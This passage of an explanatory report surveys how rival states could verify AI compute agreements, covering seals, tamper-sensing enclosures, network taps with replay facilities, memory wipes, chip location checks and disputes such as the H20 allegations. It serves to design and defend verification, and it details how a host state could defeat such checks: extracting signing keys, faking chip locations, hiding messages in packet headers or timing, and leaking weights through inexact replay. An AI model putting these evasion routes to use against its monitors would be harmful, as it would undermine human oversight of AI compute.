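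Petrie and Aarne accept that attackers can defeat some seals, but think it would be difficult to do this across a large part of a data centre without being noticed. Their view assumes that each attack carries some risk of a mistake. If a practised technician needed five minutes per seal and never made a mistake, 3,819 seals would take about 318 hours, or eight working weeks.

Optical fingerprints are hard to copy. Sandia National Laboratories developed a tag for arms control made of tiny reflective crystals scattered through a clear coating. An inspector photographs it under light from several directions, each of which makes different crystals shine. To make a copy, the host state would have to reproduce the position and angle of every crystal, so it gains little from seeing the reference photographs. It might instead try to lift the tag off in one piece and put it back, so the coating has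 to break when someone removes it. The coating also has to cover every joint through which a tool could enter.

### Meshes, covers and radio waves

Electronic enclosures monitor continuously for tampering. In a common design, a fine conductive track winds around the inside of the box, and a circuit measures its resistance or capacitance. A drill that cuts or touches the track changes the reading. Other sensors can detect radiation, laser light, sudden temperature changes and manipulation of the power supply. A battery keeps the monitoring running when the main power is off.

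The same box stores the expected sensor reading, and the verifier receives only a signed message that all is well. A host state with the signing key could replace the mesh, the sensor and the stored reading, and keep sending that message. A verifier in another country can therefore trust the mesh only as far as it trusts that the host does not have the key the mesh protects.

A cover can also generate the key from its own electrical readings, like the physical unclonable functions discussed earlier. Drilling through the cover changes the readings, so the circuit can no longer produce the key. In 2019 Vincent Immler and colleagues reported tests on 115 such covers, which they had made with ordinary flexible circuit boards and which needed no battery. They aimed for protection comparable to the second-highest FIPS 140 level, which is well short of what a treaty would need against a state.

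With this design, the verifier keeps the matching public key and can tell from a missing signature that something is wrong, without sending an inspector. The host state could replace the cover but not reproduce its key, though it could still try to steal the key while the device was using it. Petrie and Aarne suggest arranging the wiring so that nobody can reach the relevant circuits without destroying the cover. They also note that producing the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks unless the device also has faster sensors.

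Radio sensing uses a radio signal's reflections inside a case as a fingerprint. An antenna sends out the signal, and its reflections depend on the position of every object inside. Paul Staat and colleagues (2022) tested this in server cases and detected needles as thin as 0.1 millimetres under ideal conditions. Detection is harder in a running server because its fans and changing temperature also affect the signal. Petrie and Aarne point out that the tests used only metal probes, so plastic or glass tools might be harder to detect.

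In this form, radio sensing has the same weakness as a mesh, because the device checks itself. Johannes Tobisch and colleagues (2023) found a way to give the reference reading to the verifier. They put movable mirrors in a room and recorded its radio response for many arrangements of the mirrors. The verifier keeps these recordings secret and later asks for the responses to a few arrangements. If anyone has moved an object, the new responses will not match the recordings. The host state can't prepare the answers in advance because it doesn't know which arrangements the verifier will choose. The researchers mention data centres as a possible use, but a room full of fans, moving air and technicians would be a much harder test than a quiet store of warheads.

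### Cameras, server enclosures and monitored memory

Scher and Thiergart consider inspections and security cameras a low-tech approach that states could adopt immediately. Cameras could show when someone opened a rack, and the host state could not block a camera without the verifier noticing. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a trusted party install the cameras and make sure the pictures reveal nothing about the computations. Existing nuclear monitoring cameras sign their pictures inside a sealed housing, so the host state cannot simply replace them with old footage. The state could still extract the camera's key or stage a false scene in front of the lens. Cameras also cannot show what happens inside a closed server.

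TamperSec, a startup, is developing an enclosure for existing AI servers. Enclosing the whole server would protect the connections between processor and memory that TEE.fail and DDRop exploited. But it would not reveal anything the host state had done to the server earlier, so inspectors would need to examine each server before enclosing it. Under a treaty, both sides would also have to trust TamperSec as a supplier, and a hostile team with full knowledge of the design would need to test the product.

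Another of Petrie and Aarne's options puts the monitor in the high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI chip and hold the weights. The monitor could read the weights directly, so a hidden circuit in the AI chip could not substitute a harmless copy. The monitor could also check samples of the AI chip's calculations. Such memory is difficult to make, and all the leading AI chips use it, so one design might work with many of them. Two of its main makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, are South Korean, so neither the United States nor China would control production. China might still object that South Korea is an American ally.

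Current memory has little or no programmable computing power, although memory makers are trying to add some. Monitored memory would not detect drilling or probing, so it would still need an enclosure. An AI chip could also be rigged to store its weights in scrambled form and unscramble them after reading them, so the monitor would hash meaningless numbers. Checking the calculations should expose this, because the scrambled weights would not produce the chip's results.

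The table compares what the host state would have to do to defeat each design.

| Design | Who can read the result? | Where is the reference reading? | What would the host state need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal seal | The verifier, after removing it | With the verifier | An invisible repair or a copy of the hidden marks |
| Reflective tag | Anyone with a suitable camera | With the verifier | A way to remove and replace the tag intact |
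| Conductive mesh | The device, which reports to the verifier | Inside the device | The device's signing key |
| Cover that generates a key | The verifier, who sees whether signatures still arrive | With the verifier, as a public key | The key, stolen while the device is using it |
| Radio sensor in a server | The device, which reports to the verifier | Inside the device | The device's signing key |
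| Radio sensor with movable mirrors | The verifier | With the verifier, in secret | A way to predict the room's response |
| Camera | The verifier | With the verifier, as earlier pictures | The camera's key or a convincing false scene |
| Monitored memory | The memory's processor, which reports to the verifier | In the declared weights and calculations | The processor's key or a dishonest memory maker |

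Whoever makes a sensor could leave a weakness in it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc build the enclosures for the other bloc's chips, which would give each bloc a strong reason to make them hard to open. The treaty would then keep the builder away from the finished devices so that the builder could not exploit a backdoor. They would not have each bloc build the other's guarantee processors, because the builder might be able to use a hidden flaw to restrict its rival's chips.

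### From an intact seal to a credible log

An intact enclosure makes a log more credible only if the hardware was uncompromised and the key was secret when the enclosure was closed. The verifier can then infer that the key has stayed inside, that only the approved device could have used it, and that the signed records are therefore genuine.

This reasoning fails if the enclosure is found broken, and even records made before the last inspection can then be in doubt. Suppose inspectors find a chip's enclosure intact on 1 March and broken on 1 April. The verifier received record 88 on 10 March, but cannot tell whether someone broke the enclosure before or after that date. Records from February may also be in doubt, because if China kept them in its own storage, it could have used the extracted key to replace them with forgeries dated February.

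Several precautions would limit the damage. If the data centre sends out one top hash a day, as in the public logs described earlier, nobody can rewrite what the verifier has already received. An electronic seal or camera can narrow down when the break occurred. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that devices record when their power goes off, so that inspectors can ask about any gap long enough for tampering. Another defence, from cryptographers, is for the device to regularly replace its signing key and erase the old one, so that a thief who extracted the April key could not sign records for February.

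None of these precautions reveals which weights ran on the chip. A broken seal shows only that the host state had an opportunity to cheat. Nuclear inspectors have had the same problem. After Iran removed surveillance cameras in 2022, the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's centrifuge production, and reinstalling the cameras could not recover what had gone unrecorded.

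The verifier can at least calculate how much forbidden work the chips in doubt could have done. If 100 enclosures held one H100 each and were in doubt for 30 days, their chips could have supplied 72,000 chip-hours, less than 3% of the forbidden run in the earlier example. If each enclosure held a rack of 72 chips, 54 broken enclosures would be enough for the entire run. Smaller enclosures are harder to design, but they leave fewer chips in doubt when one breaks.

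### Should a chip destroy itself?

A chip that disables itself could hold a state to its promises even after it had stopped caring about getting caught. It would also make stealing a chip less useful. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this:

- Capacitors could send a damaging voltage through the chip. Engineers could add them to existing designs.
- Antifuses, tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently, could block circuits throughout the chip. The chipmaker would have to build in thousands or millions of them.
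- Nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, could destroy the chip's surface. It would complicate manufacturing and might be dangerous.

The objection is that anyone who can set off the mechanism can destroy a rival's data centre. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* would keep the mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that no outside message could trigger it, but this would not prevent every kind of sabotage. In Petrie and colleagues' design, the mechanism also goes off if the battery fails, since an attacker might otherwise disconnect the battery. A supplier could therefore do great damage with batteries designed to fail on a certain date. Someone who disrupted a building's cooling might also trigger the temperature sensors in thousands of chips at once.

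False alarms would cause losses too. If one device in 1,000 raised a false alarm each year, a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose 100 chips a year. With a tamper-evident design, the same alarms would lead to 100 inspections instead.

One compromise would be to erase only the signing key. The chip would keep working but could no longer sign its records, and after a false alarm inspectors could examine it and register a new key. Petrie and Aarne point out that this would not stop a determined state from using the chip. Even if the chip also needed the key to decrypt its firmware, one disloyal employee of the chipmaker could leak an unencrypted copy that worked on every device. Erasing keys therefore suits verification better than enforcement. An attacker could still sabotage verification by triggering erasure throughout a data centre, which would leave the verifier without trustworthy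 records. The host state could also do this to its own chips and blame a foreign attacker.

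## Can commitments be made without a chip both sides trust?

A model has to enter a data centre and its answers have to leave, usually through cables. Cankaya and colleagues propose hashing the traffic on those cables, so that nobody has to rely on an AI chip to hash its own memory. Their design copies the traffic with devices called network taps. It contains processors from both sides but none that both sides must trust.

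The taps cover every link between the data centre and the outside world. These links carry far less data than the links among the chips. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that tapping the external links would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price.

### Inside the gateway

Each link passes through what Cankaya and colleagues call a Secure Gateway Device. It handles an outgoing answer like this:

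1. Random numbers: before the traffic arrives, the host state and the verifier create shared random numbers through a commit-then-reveal exchange like True2F's. If the host state's number is 1011 and the verifier's is 0110, the result has a 1 wherever they differ, giving 1101.
2. Cleaning: every packet of data has a header containing addresses and technical settings. The sender can choose some of these settings freely and could hide a message in them. A component called an active warden overwrites them, using the agreed random numbers where it needs unpredictable values.
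3. Retiming: the warden holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them carry no message.
4. Hashing: the verifier's processor hashes the contents of a fixed number of packets at a time, leaving out the headers.
5. Splitting: the hashes leave on their own optical fibre. A passive splitter, essentially strands of glass fused together, sends the host state a copy of the light. The host state recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and confirms that the verifier is receiving nothing else.
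6. Retiming the hashes: a device controlled by the host state receives the hashes and sends them on at its own pace. This removes any message hidden in their timing or in the light itself. Another splitter lets the verifier's processor check that the host state's device has not changed them.

The verifier stores the hashes, and the host state stores the contents. If the traffic inside the data centre is encrypted, the host state must also keep the encryption keys, or nobody could read the contents later.

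The verifier might guess what a hash covers, as it could with an openly published model. Chat services often send answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a model's vocabulary might be only 200,000 tokens. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one very fast chip could guess a meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing 100 packets together.

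Storing the data a cluster sends out is affordable. By an upper estimate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would send out 1,260 petabytes a year, which would fit on about €22.5 million worth of hard drives. That is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

### What each side still has to trust

| Part | Who has to trust it | What protects the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Each side's random number device | The side that supplied it | The other side's number also goes into the result |
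| Active warden | Neither side | Both sides can compare the cleaned packets with the agreed numbers |
| Hash processor | The verifier | The host state recalculates every hash |
| Retiming device for the hashes | The host state | The verifier's processor compares the hashes before and after |
| Splitters | Both sides | Both can inspect them, because they contain only glass |

Inspecting fused glass under a microscope is much easier than vetting a rival's chips. But the verifier's hash processor would spend years in the host state's building, like the AI chips in other schemes. If the host state could open the processor unnoticed, it could make the processor hash harmless data, then recalculate the same false hashes and declare them correct. The verifier therefore still has to protect its devices, though the design leaves it with fewer and simpler ones.

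Cankaya and colleagues suggest building these taps from field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs). Engineers configure an FPGA's circuits after manufacture, so a dishonest factory would find it hard to sabotage them. Cankaya's working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a complete verification system that includes the taps. Ideally, the system would use several taps from different suppliers and compare their hashes. The paper also calls for cameras, sensors or guards to watch the equipment, because seals and signing keys alone may not stop a capable state.

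The scheme still uses signing keys. The hashes have to travel from the host state's building to the verifier, and in Cankaya's account the taps sign them. If the verifier had its own recorder at the end of the fibre, a copied key would be less useful than in on-chip logging, because a forged hash would also have to enter that fibre. Without such a recorder, a host state with the key could replace the log after it left the tap. The location of the verifier's end of the fibre is still an open question.

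### From traffic to weights

The taps don't capture the weights in use inside the chips, so the verifier has to infer from the chips' inputs and outputs which weights they used.

If a tapped cable is a cluster's only connection, its model file must arrive through that cable. The host state says which hashes cover the file, and a sealed facility can later confirm that the file matches them. The facility could also hash the whole file to produce a single weight commitment.

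This establishes which file entered the cluster but not which model answered a particular request, so the facility reruns a sample of the work. In the earlier example with the input 1, 2, 0, 1, the taps would record 120 from the real weights, while the facility would get 90 from the declared ones. The mismatch would expose the false declaration even if no AI chip reported its memory accurately.

Different weights can give the same answer. The weights 14, 49, 33 and 8 also produce 120 from this input, but they turn 1, 1, 1, 1 into 104 instead of 103, so a larger sample would reveal the difference. Cankaya suggests that the host state also record hashes of the numbers a model calculates on the way to its answer, to distinguish models that produce the same text.

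### One challenged request

Suppose a cluster sends one token per packet, and each hash covers 150 packets. The model answers one user's request with 120 tokens, then another user's with 70. If the cluster sends nothing else, the first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. Real traffic would mix these packets with many others. The host state stores the requests, the answers and a list showing which hash covers which tokens.

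The online version of the working paper *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes what would happen after the verifier, months later, picks the first hash at random.

The verifier sends its choice through a one-way link into a sealed facility inside the host state's data centre. The facility has at least three small computer clusters, built separately by the host state, the verifier and a third party. The host state sends every cluster the contents of the 150 packets, the two requests, the declared model and the settings used to run it. Each cluster then rebuilds the packets and checks their hash, reruns both requests, and checks whether the work complied with the treaty.

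The three clusters compare their verdicts, and a result leaves the facility only if they all agree. The result passes through splitters and a retiming device like those in the gateway. If everything is in order, it might contain only the hash the verifier chose. The facility works like the information barriers in warhead inspections, which show inspectors only a pass or a fail.

A computer simple enough for a state to trust would be too slow to run a large model. Cankaya would therefore let each party pair untrusted fast AI chips with a simple computer that it trusts. The simple computer sends the request to the fast chips but withholds the recorded answer, then compares their answer with the recorded one. Compromised chips cannot fake a match because they do not have access to the recorded answer.

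If the host state cannot supply contents that match the hash, it fails the challenge. If the repeated calculation gives a different result, the cause could be a false declaration by the host state or a technical fault. If the three clusters disagree, nothing leaves the facility and the two sides have to investigate.

Requiring agreement protects the host state's secrets, but it lets any of the three parties block a verdict. *Verde* (2025) describes a way to find out which computer is wrong when computers disagree about a machine-learning job. The protocol finds the step where their results diverge, then the single operation within that step. If each comparison halved the range of possible steps, 20 comparisons would locate one bad step in a million. A referee repeats only the disputed operation, so it could be a much less powerful machine than the ones it checks, and perhaps one that both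 sides could vet.

### How much do 3,200 challenges prove?

Cankaya and colleagues' figure is correct. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges miss them all with probability 0.999<sup>3,200</sup>, or 4.1%, which leaves a 95.9% chance of catching at least one.

However, for the cluster that sends out 1,260 petabytes a year, 0.1% of the log is 1.26 petabytes, enough for 1,260 copies of a one-terabyte model. To have the same chance of catching a single copy, the verifier would need about 4 million challenges a year, or 11,000 a day (assuming the copy takes up a proportionate share of the records).

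Replaying 4 million challenges may still be practical. If each challenge meant regenerating 1,000 tokens, the total would be 4 billion tokens. One chip could generate them in about 23 days at the 2,000 tokens a second per chip that Cankaya and colleagues assume. Three clusters would each have to do this work, and slower replay methods would take longer, but the facility would still be tiny compared with the data centre.

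### Getting the same answer twice

Replay works best if it reproduces the original answer exactly, and rounding makes this difficult. Suppose a chip rounds every result to a whole number. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, which rounds to 1, so the total is 101. AI chips round much more finely, but they group their sums differently depending on the hardware, the software and the number of requests they process together.

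Cankaya argues that the host state can solve this by recording those details. Only one of them, the number of requests processed together, changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has written software that reproduces the exact arithmetic of a small model, Qwen3 4B, but it is not yet efficient. Cankaya and colleagues also cite software that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2026, which makes a large commercial model's results repeatable with apparently little loss of speed.

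A reader of the online version objected that one unpredictable component in the software would break exact replay, and that any update might introduce one. Cankaya replied that repeated runs normally match if the setup stays the same. The reader accepted this for finished models but not for training, where each step depends on the one before. Cankaya advises starting with finished models and relying on tests of newly trained models until researchers have better ways to check training.

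If replay were inexact, the facility would have to accept small differences between answers, and the host state could choose those differences to hide information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, with the best current method for inexact replay, a cluster of 200,000 chips at full capacity could leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days. They consider this by far the largest remaining leak.

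Replay also has to run on machines, including the verifier's, that handle the host state's secrets. Even a few leaked bits could matter. For example, the verifier's cluster could leak one bit by deliberately giving a wrong answer, so the two sides would have to agree in advance how many faults to tolerate.

Zero-knowledge proofs might remove this danger. They would let the host state prove that a committed model produced a given answer without revealing the weights, so the verifier would not need a machine in the facility. But these proofs are very slow to produce. One system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on an NVIDIA A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens.

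Even this speed is useful if the verifier checks a random sample of requests. Cankaya calculates that 100 such chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. In a data centre that handles 17 billion requests a day, that could still be up to 4.8 million requests. Larger models would need more time per proof, and nobody has yet produced such proofs efficiently for the exact rounding that AI chips use.

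### What the taps could miss

Nobody has built the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues simulated part of it in software at about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, over 2,500 times as much. Most of the parts exist separately. Germany's stock exchange, for example, uses dozens of FPGA-based taps to record trading traffic. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months, but specialists would then have to attack it to test its security.

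The scheme also assumes that information leaves the site only through the taps. Someone could carry a disk out, or the host state could communicate with its chips by radio or through the power supply. The verifier would need to monitor the site for such channels, a task Cankaya and colleagues leave to others. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to keep hidden communication below a few kilobits a second than to eliminate it. That rate would be far too slow for copying a large model, but it would be enough to send a short answer, which can also be valuable.

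Taps at the edge of the cluster make it hard to get results out, but they do not stop the host state from running a secret job inside. The host state could therefore keep improving a forbidden model on the chips for months, then leave the treaty and take the model.

To prevent this, the verifier could require the host state to wipe the cluster's memory periodically. *Memory Wipes* (samdorey) reports tests of this idea by the engineering company Amodo Design. The verifier sends the computer a starting number, and the computer uses it to calculate enough numbers to fill its memory. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them. A computer that answers correctly must have stored the numbers, which leaves no room for a hidden model.

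The tests used NVIDIA H200 chips. From the results, samdorey estimates that wiping the working memory of one tray of NVIDIA's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes. A daily wipe would take up about 3% of the chips' time. Disks take much longer to wipe. One advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second slowed to about 160, and filling its one terabyte took roughly an hour and a half. At that rate, a system with 15 terabytes of disk would need more than 24 hours. Amodo plans to test writing to several disks at once, and data centres could also keep their disks apart from the chips. All the memory has to be wiped at the same time, or the host state could move a hidden model from one part to another.

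### On the chip or on the cable?

Baker and colleagues treat on-chip and off-chip monitoring as separate layers of verification. They compare three technical layers:

| Layer | Evidence | Main advantage | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chip | The chip's own record of its work | The most detailed view of what the chip did | Unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
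| Network taps | Data exchanged between chips | Some versions could be fitted to existing chips | Technical, logistical and security problems; the strongest versions need new hardware beside the chip |
| Sensors such as power meters | The chips' total activity, compared with declared work that trusted machines can repeat | Could be fitted to existing chips | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs separate trusted clusters |

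Their network taps differ from those of Cankaya and colleagues. Theirs would examine traffic between chips, and both sides would vet the taps. FlexHEG counts as one version of this design.

Cankaya advises researchers to give very low priority to processors that two rival states would both trust. Attempts to authenticate much simpler electronics for nuclear inspections have failed for years, which supports this advice. A new AI chip also takes years to design and deploy, whereas splitters and FPGAs are already on sale. Harack and colleagues, who made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, also found that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, and some with existing hardware.

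The case for on-chip logging is that a trustworthy chip would record a secret job even if the job's results never left the building. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error when a verifier checks a host state's claims. Taps at the edge of the data centre can only show that the declared work explains the traffic, so the verifier must work out from the chips' capacity whether they could have done other work as well.

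Taps inside the data centre would narrow this gap. Taps on the network that connects chips to storage could record which weights the cluster loads and which it saves during training. Taps on the links between chips could expose secret jobs that need many chips to work together. Cankaya estimates that such taps would add 0.2% to 1.5% to the cost of the data centre, even if they recorded only random samples of the traffic. Amodo Design is studying whether splitters leave enough light for the fastest of these links to keep working.

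But chips in the same rack often communicate through copper wires, which a passive splitter can't tap. To copy that traffic, the verifier would need the makers of the switches or signal boosters to add an extra output to their products. The verifier would then have to trust another vendor's chips, which the taps were meant to avoid.

Taps and replay look more promising than on-chip logs for a treaty about models in use, because outsiders get little from a model unless its answers leave the data centre. Training is harder to monitor this way, since a long run can proceed with little traffic leaving the cluster. A treaty that limited training would need internal taps, frequent memory wipes or an on-chip record.

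Baker and colleagues would use several layers together, since each has different weaknesses. A host state that altered its chips' logs would still have to make them match hashes the verifier already held. If a chip's log listed one model but the traffic from the same hour could only have come from another, the verifier would know which hour to investigate, even if it didn't know whether the chip, the tap or the replay was at fault.

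## Would rival states accept such a scheme, and how soon could it run?

All these layers put one state's equipment or inspectors inside another state's data centres. Governments have already quarrelled over much less. In 2025, China challenged NVIDIA over commercial chips that no treaty covered.

### The H20 dispute

The H20 is a slower chip that NVIDIA designed to meet American limits on exports to China. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025, then said in July that it would allow sales again. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the chip. The regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted advanced chips to include location tracking, and said that American AI experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

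The regulator published no technical evidence. NVIDIA denied the allegation, and in August its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. He argued that building them in would help hackers. A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster still called the H20 unsafe. News agencies reported that Chinese officials had discouraged companies from buying it and that NVIDIA had told suppliers to pause production.

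Neither China nor NVIDIA proved its case. NVIDIA could not easily have done so, since photographing a single layer of a chip this size might take years. Its denial also covered only the chips as they were, and whoever holds the firmware-signing key could add functions later. China also had a commercial motive, because it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. Under a treaty, a host state could make the same allegation, whether or not it believed it, and lose almost nothing by doing so.

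### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The American proposals that worried China include the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025. It would direct the US Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The act was not yet law on 4 December 2026. Congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the annual defence bill, and on 3 December Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval they needed.

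As drafted, the bill would accept inspections of facilities, companies' own statements or a signal from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). To get the signal, a server at a known location sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within a millisecond, the chip must be less than 150 kilometres away. The research centre CSET estimates that the best accuracy is about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That would usually identify the country but not the building.

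These checks also depend on key custody. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract a chip's private key and use it to fake the chip's location. For example, a chip could run in Shanghai while a computer in Singapore used its key to answer the location checks.

The US Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to a request to confirm his account. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* supports Foster's view, since it rates software-based location checks as needing engineering work but no fundamental research.

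On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for confirming the identity and location of chips for US government audits. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. Three days later, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed that computers containing its chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

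Customers know they are using Fleet Intelligence, so it is not the hidden backdoor that China alleged. Still, it gives Chinese officials an example of an American chipmaker helping its government track chips abroad. China had already denounced the Chip Security Act and two related measures in July, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

The Act would help the United States track exported chips, but it would not let China check chips in American data centres. A treaty between the two countries would have to do both.

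### The Clipper chip

The United States government had an earlier dispute with its own citizens over access to hardware. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and two federal agencies each held half of that key. Investigators with legal authorisation could combine the halves and listen to a call.

Because the key was split, neither agency could use it alone. But both agencies belonged to the same government, so the split did little to reassure anyone who distrusted that government, including foreign buyers.

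The design also had a technical flaw. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data that investigators would need to recover the call's key. The receiving chip accepted any block that passed a 16-bit check. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed, after about 65,000 attempts on average. The call would then go ahead, but investigators could not decrypt it. A block could pass the check without containing the right data, just as a signature can be valid when the hash it signs is wrong.

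Few people bought Clipper devices, and the government abandoned the plan within a few years. Reber cited Clipper in 2025 as a reason to keep backdoors out of NVIDIA's chips. The comparison is strongest for firmware and licence keys, whose holder could spy on a data centre or shut it down, and weaker for a record-signing key, whose holder could forge a log but not decrypt anyone's model.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* likewise considers remote shutdown the hardest feature for states to accept. It points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency works with the consent of its members and cannot remotely switch off their nuclear facilities. A scheme that only collects evidence would avoid this objection, but not the fear of spying.

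### How soon could each part be ready?

Estimates differ mainly because they assume different amounts of access and new hardware.

| Part of a scheme | Estimate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Almost immediately, according to MIRI | The host state lets inspectors into its data centres |
| A separate secure processor on existing chips | Under two years to design and test, according to Scher and Thiergart | Both sides trust the processor |
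| On-chip mechanisms | 5.5 to 8 years, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | Leading chipmakers develop them, and new chips then take four years to spread |
| FlexHEG enclosures | Two to four years to deploy after development, according to Petrie and Aarne | The design fits easily into current servers |
| Network taps | A few months for a demonstration, according to Cankaya and colleagues | A small team can combine parts that mostly exist already |

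The figure for on-chip mechanisms comes from earlier work by Aarne and colleagues, who allowed 18 months to four years for development. If chipmakers started in January 2027, widespread use would begin between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that this may be too late. New features are easier to impose now because a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, but their dominance could erode by about 2032 on the paper's pessimistic estimate or 2036 on its optimistic one.

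That deadline matters more for export controls than for a treaty. If China and the United States both agreed to logging, each could order its own chipmakers to add it. New manufacturers elsewhere would still make it harder to keep a complete register of chips.

The same study puts on-chip operation counting, Shavit's scheme and FlexHEG in its "requires R&D" category, which covers plausible ideas that have no working prototype. It rates physical inspection as deployable now, but cites a finding that the most demanding audits, which include destructive testing and continuous monitoring, are not yet feasible. It does not rate network taps. Its ratings come from one author's reading of published work, so they could miss progress inside companies or intelligence agencies.

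Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, are more optimistic about chips that the verifier can reach. They assume that states move all their AI chips into monitored facilities and give inspectors continuing access. If monitoring leaves doubt, the chips are switched off, and as a last resort the facility is closed. They expect this to be enough to prevent violations, but they give no dates and leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections. The H20 dispute suggests that these objections could be the main obstacle.

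They worry more about hidden chips. They cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The forbidden run in the earlier example needs only 3,819 H100s, so it could take place in a data centre that satellites might miss.

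Harack and Trager expect existing hardware to be enough for some agreements. They help run a hardware laboratory at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and Thiergart, Petrie and Cankaya are also affiliated with it. The laboratory expects to release its first design profile in late 2026 and to support prototypes later. It brings together experience of several rival designs, but because these researchers share an affiliation, agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups.

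### When a check fails

When a check fails, states argue about the cause. In 1983, American satellites found a large Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The United States said the radar's location violated a treaty on missile defences, while the Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space. Both sides could see the building, yet the Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989. AI developers could train many generations of models in six years, so a treaty on model weights would need a faster way to settle disputes.

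The AI verification proposals cover detecting a problem in much more detail than resolving one. The procedures and figures below therefore extend the designs described earlier and are not part of any published scheme.

A mismatched hash may have an innocent cause. The host state may have supplied the wrong saved copy, put the shards in the wrong order, or stored the weights on a faulty disk. In the toy example with weights 12, 50, 33 and 8, a disk error that changes the 8 to a 9 changes the hash from 49 to 53. The chip could also have made an error without reporting it. Meta blamed such errors for six of the interruptions to its Llama 3 training run.

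A single hash does not show whether one number is wrong or all of them are, but a hash tree would help. Suppose a chip's 80-gigabyte shard is split into 80,000 one-megabyte blocks. The chip signs the top hash, and the host state keeps the block hashes. After a mismatch, a sealed facility compares the blocks one at a time. If 79,999 match, the cause is probably a small fault, although the host state might have made a small edit.

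The facility can then look for a single-bit fault by flipping each of the bad block's eight million bits in turn. A processor that hashes two gigabytes a second could test them all in about 67 minutes. If one flip restores the recorded hash, the facility has recovered the exact data that the chip hashed, which settles the dispute over that hash.

If nothing matches, the facility can rerun the declared work and compare the results with traffic from the taps. Inspectors can also give the suspect chip known weights to hash. A wrong hash would point to a fault, but a correct one would not rule out a hardware Trojan that only a rare input can trigger. In the meantime, records from other chips remain usable. The suspect chip's earlier records also remain usable if replay or other evidence supports them, but the verifier should check more of the rest.

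A broken seal may result from an urgent repair, overheating, vibration or a technician's mistake. An honest host state can make its explanation more credible by announcing repairs in advance, filming them and keeping the replaced parts. Inspectors can compare the damage with the repair record, search the server for added devices and examine the chip. If they find nothing, the cause may remain unknown, because attacks like TEE.fail can leave the processor undamaged.

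Records the verifier has received since the last clean inspection are in doubt, but matching hashes from a separate tap could still support them. The chip should get a new signing key before it returns to service, even if nobody can show that the old one leaked.

### Recovering from a leaked key

Two conflicting versions of record 88, or a new signature from a chip that inspectors had already dismantled, would suggest that someone had copied the chip's key. The host state might still be honest. A dishonest factory worker, a foreign intelligence service or the verifier itself might have stolen the key, or a weak random number generator might have exposed it.

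Further access can help narrow down where the keys leaked. If several chips from one factory have leaked keys, the factory is a more likely source than the data centre. If only chips with broken enclosures are affected, suspicion shifts to the host state. Neither pattern is proof, because a thief could choose to use only the keys that would implicate someone else.

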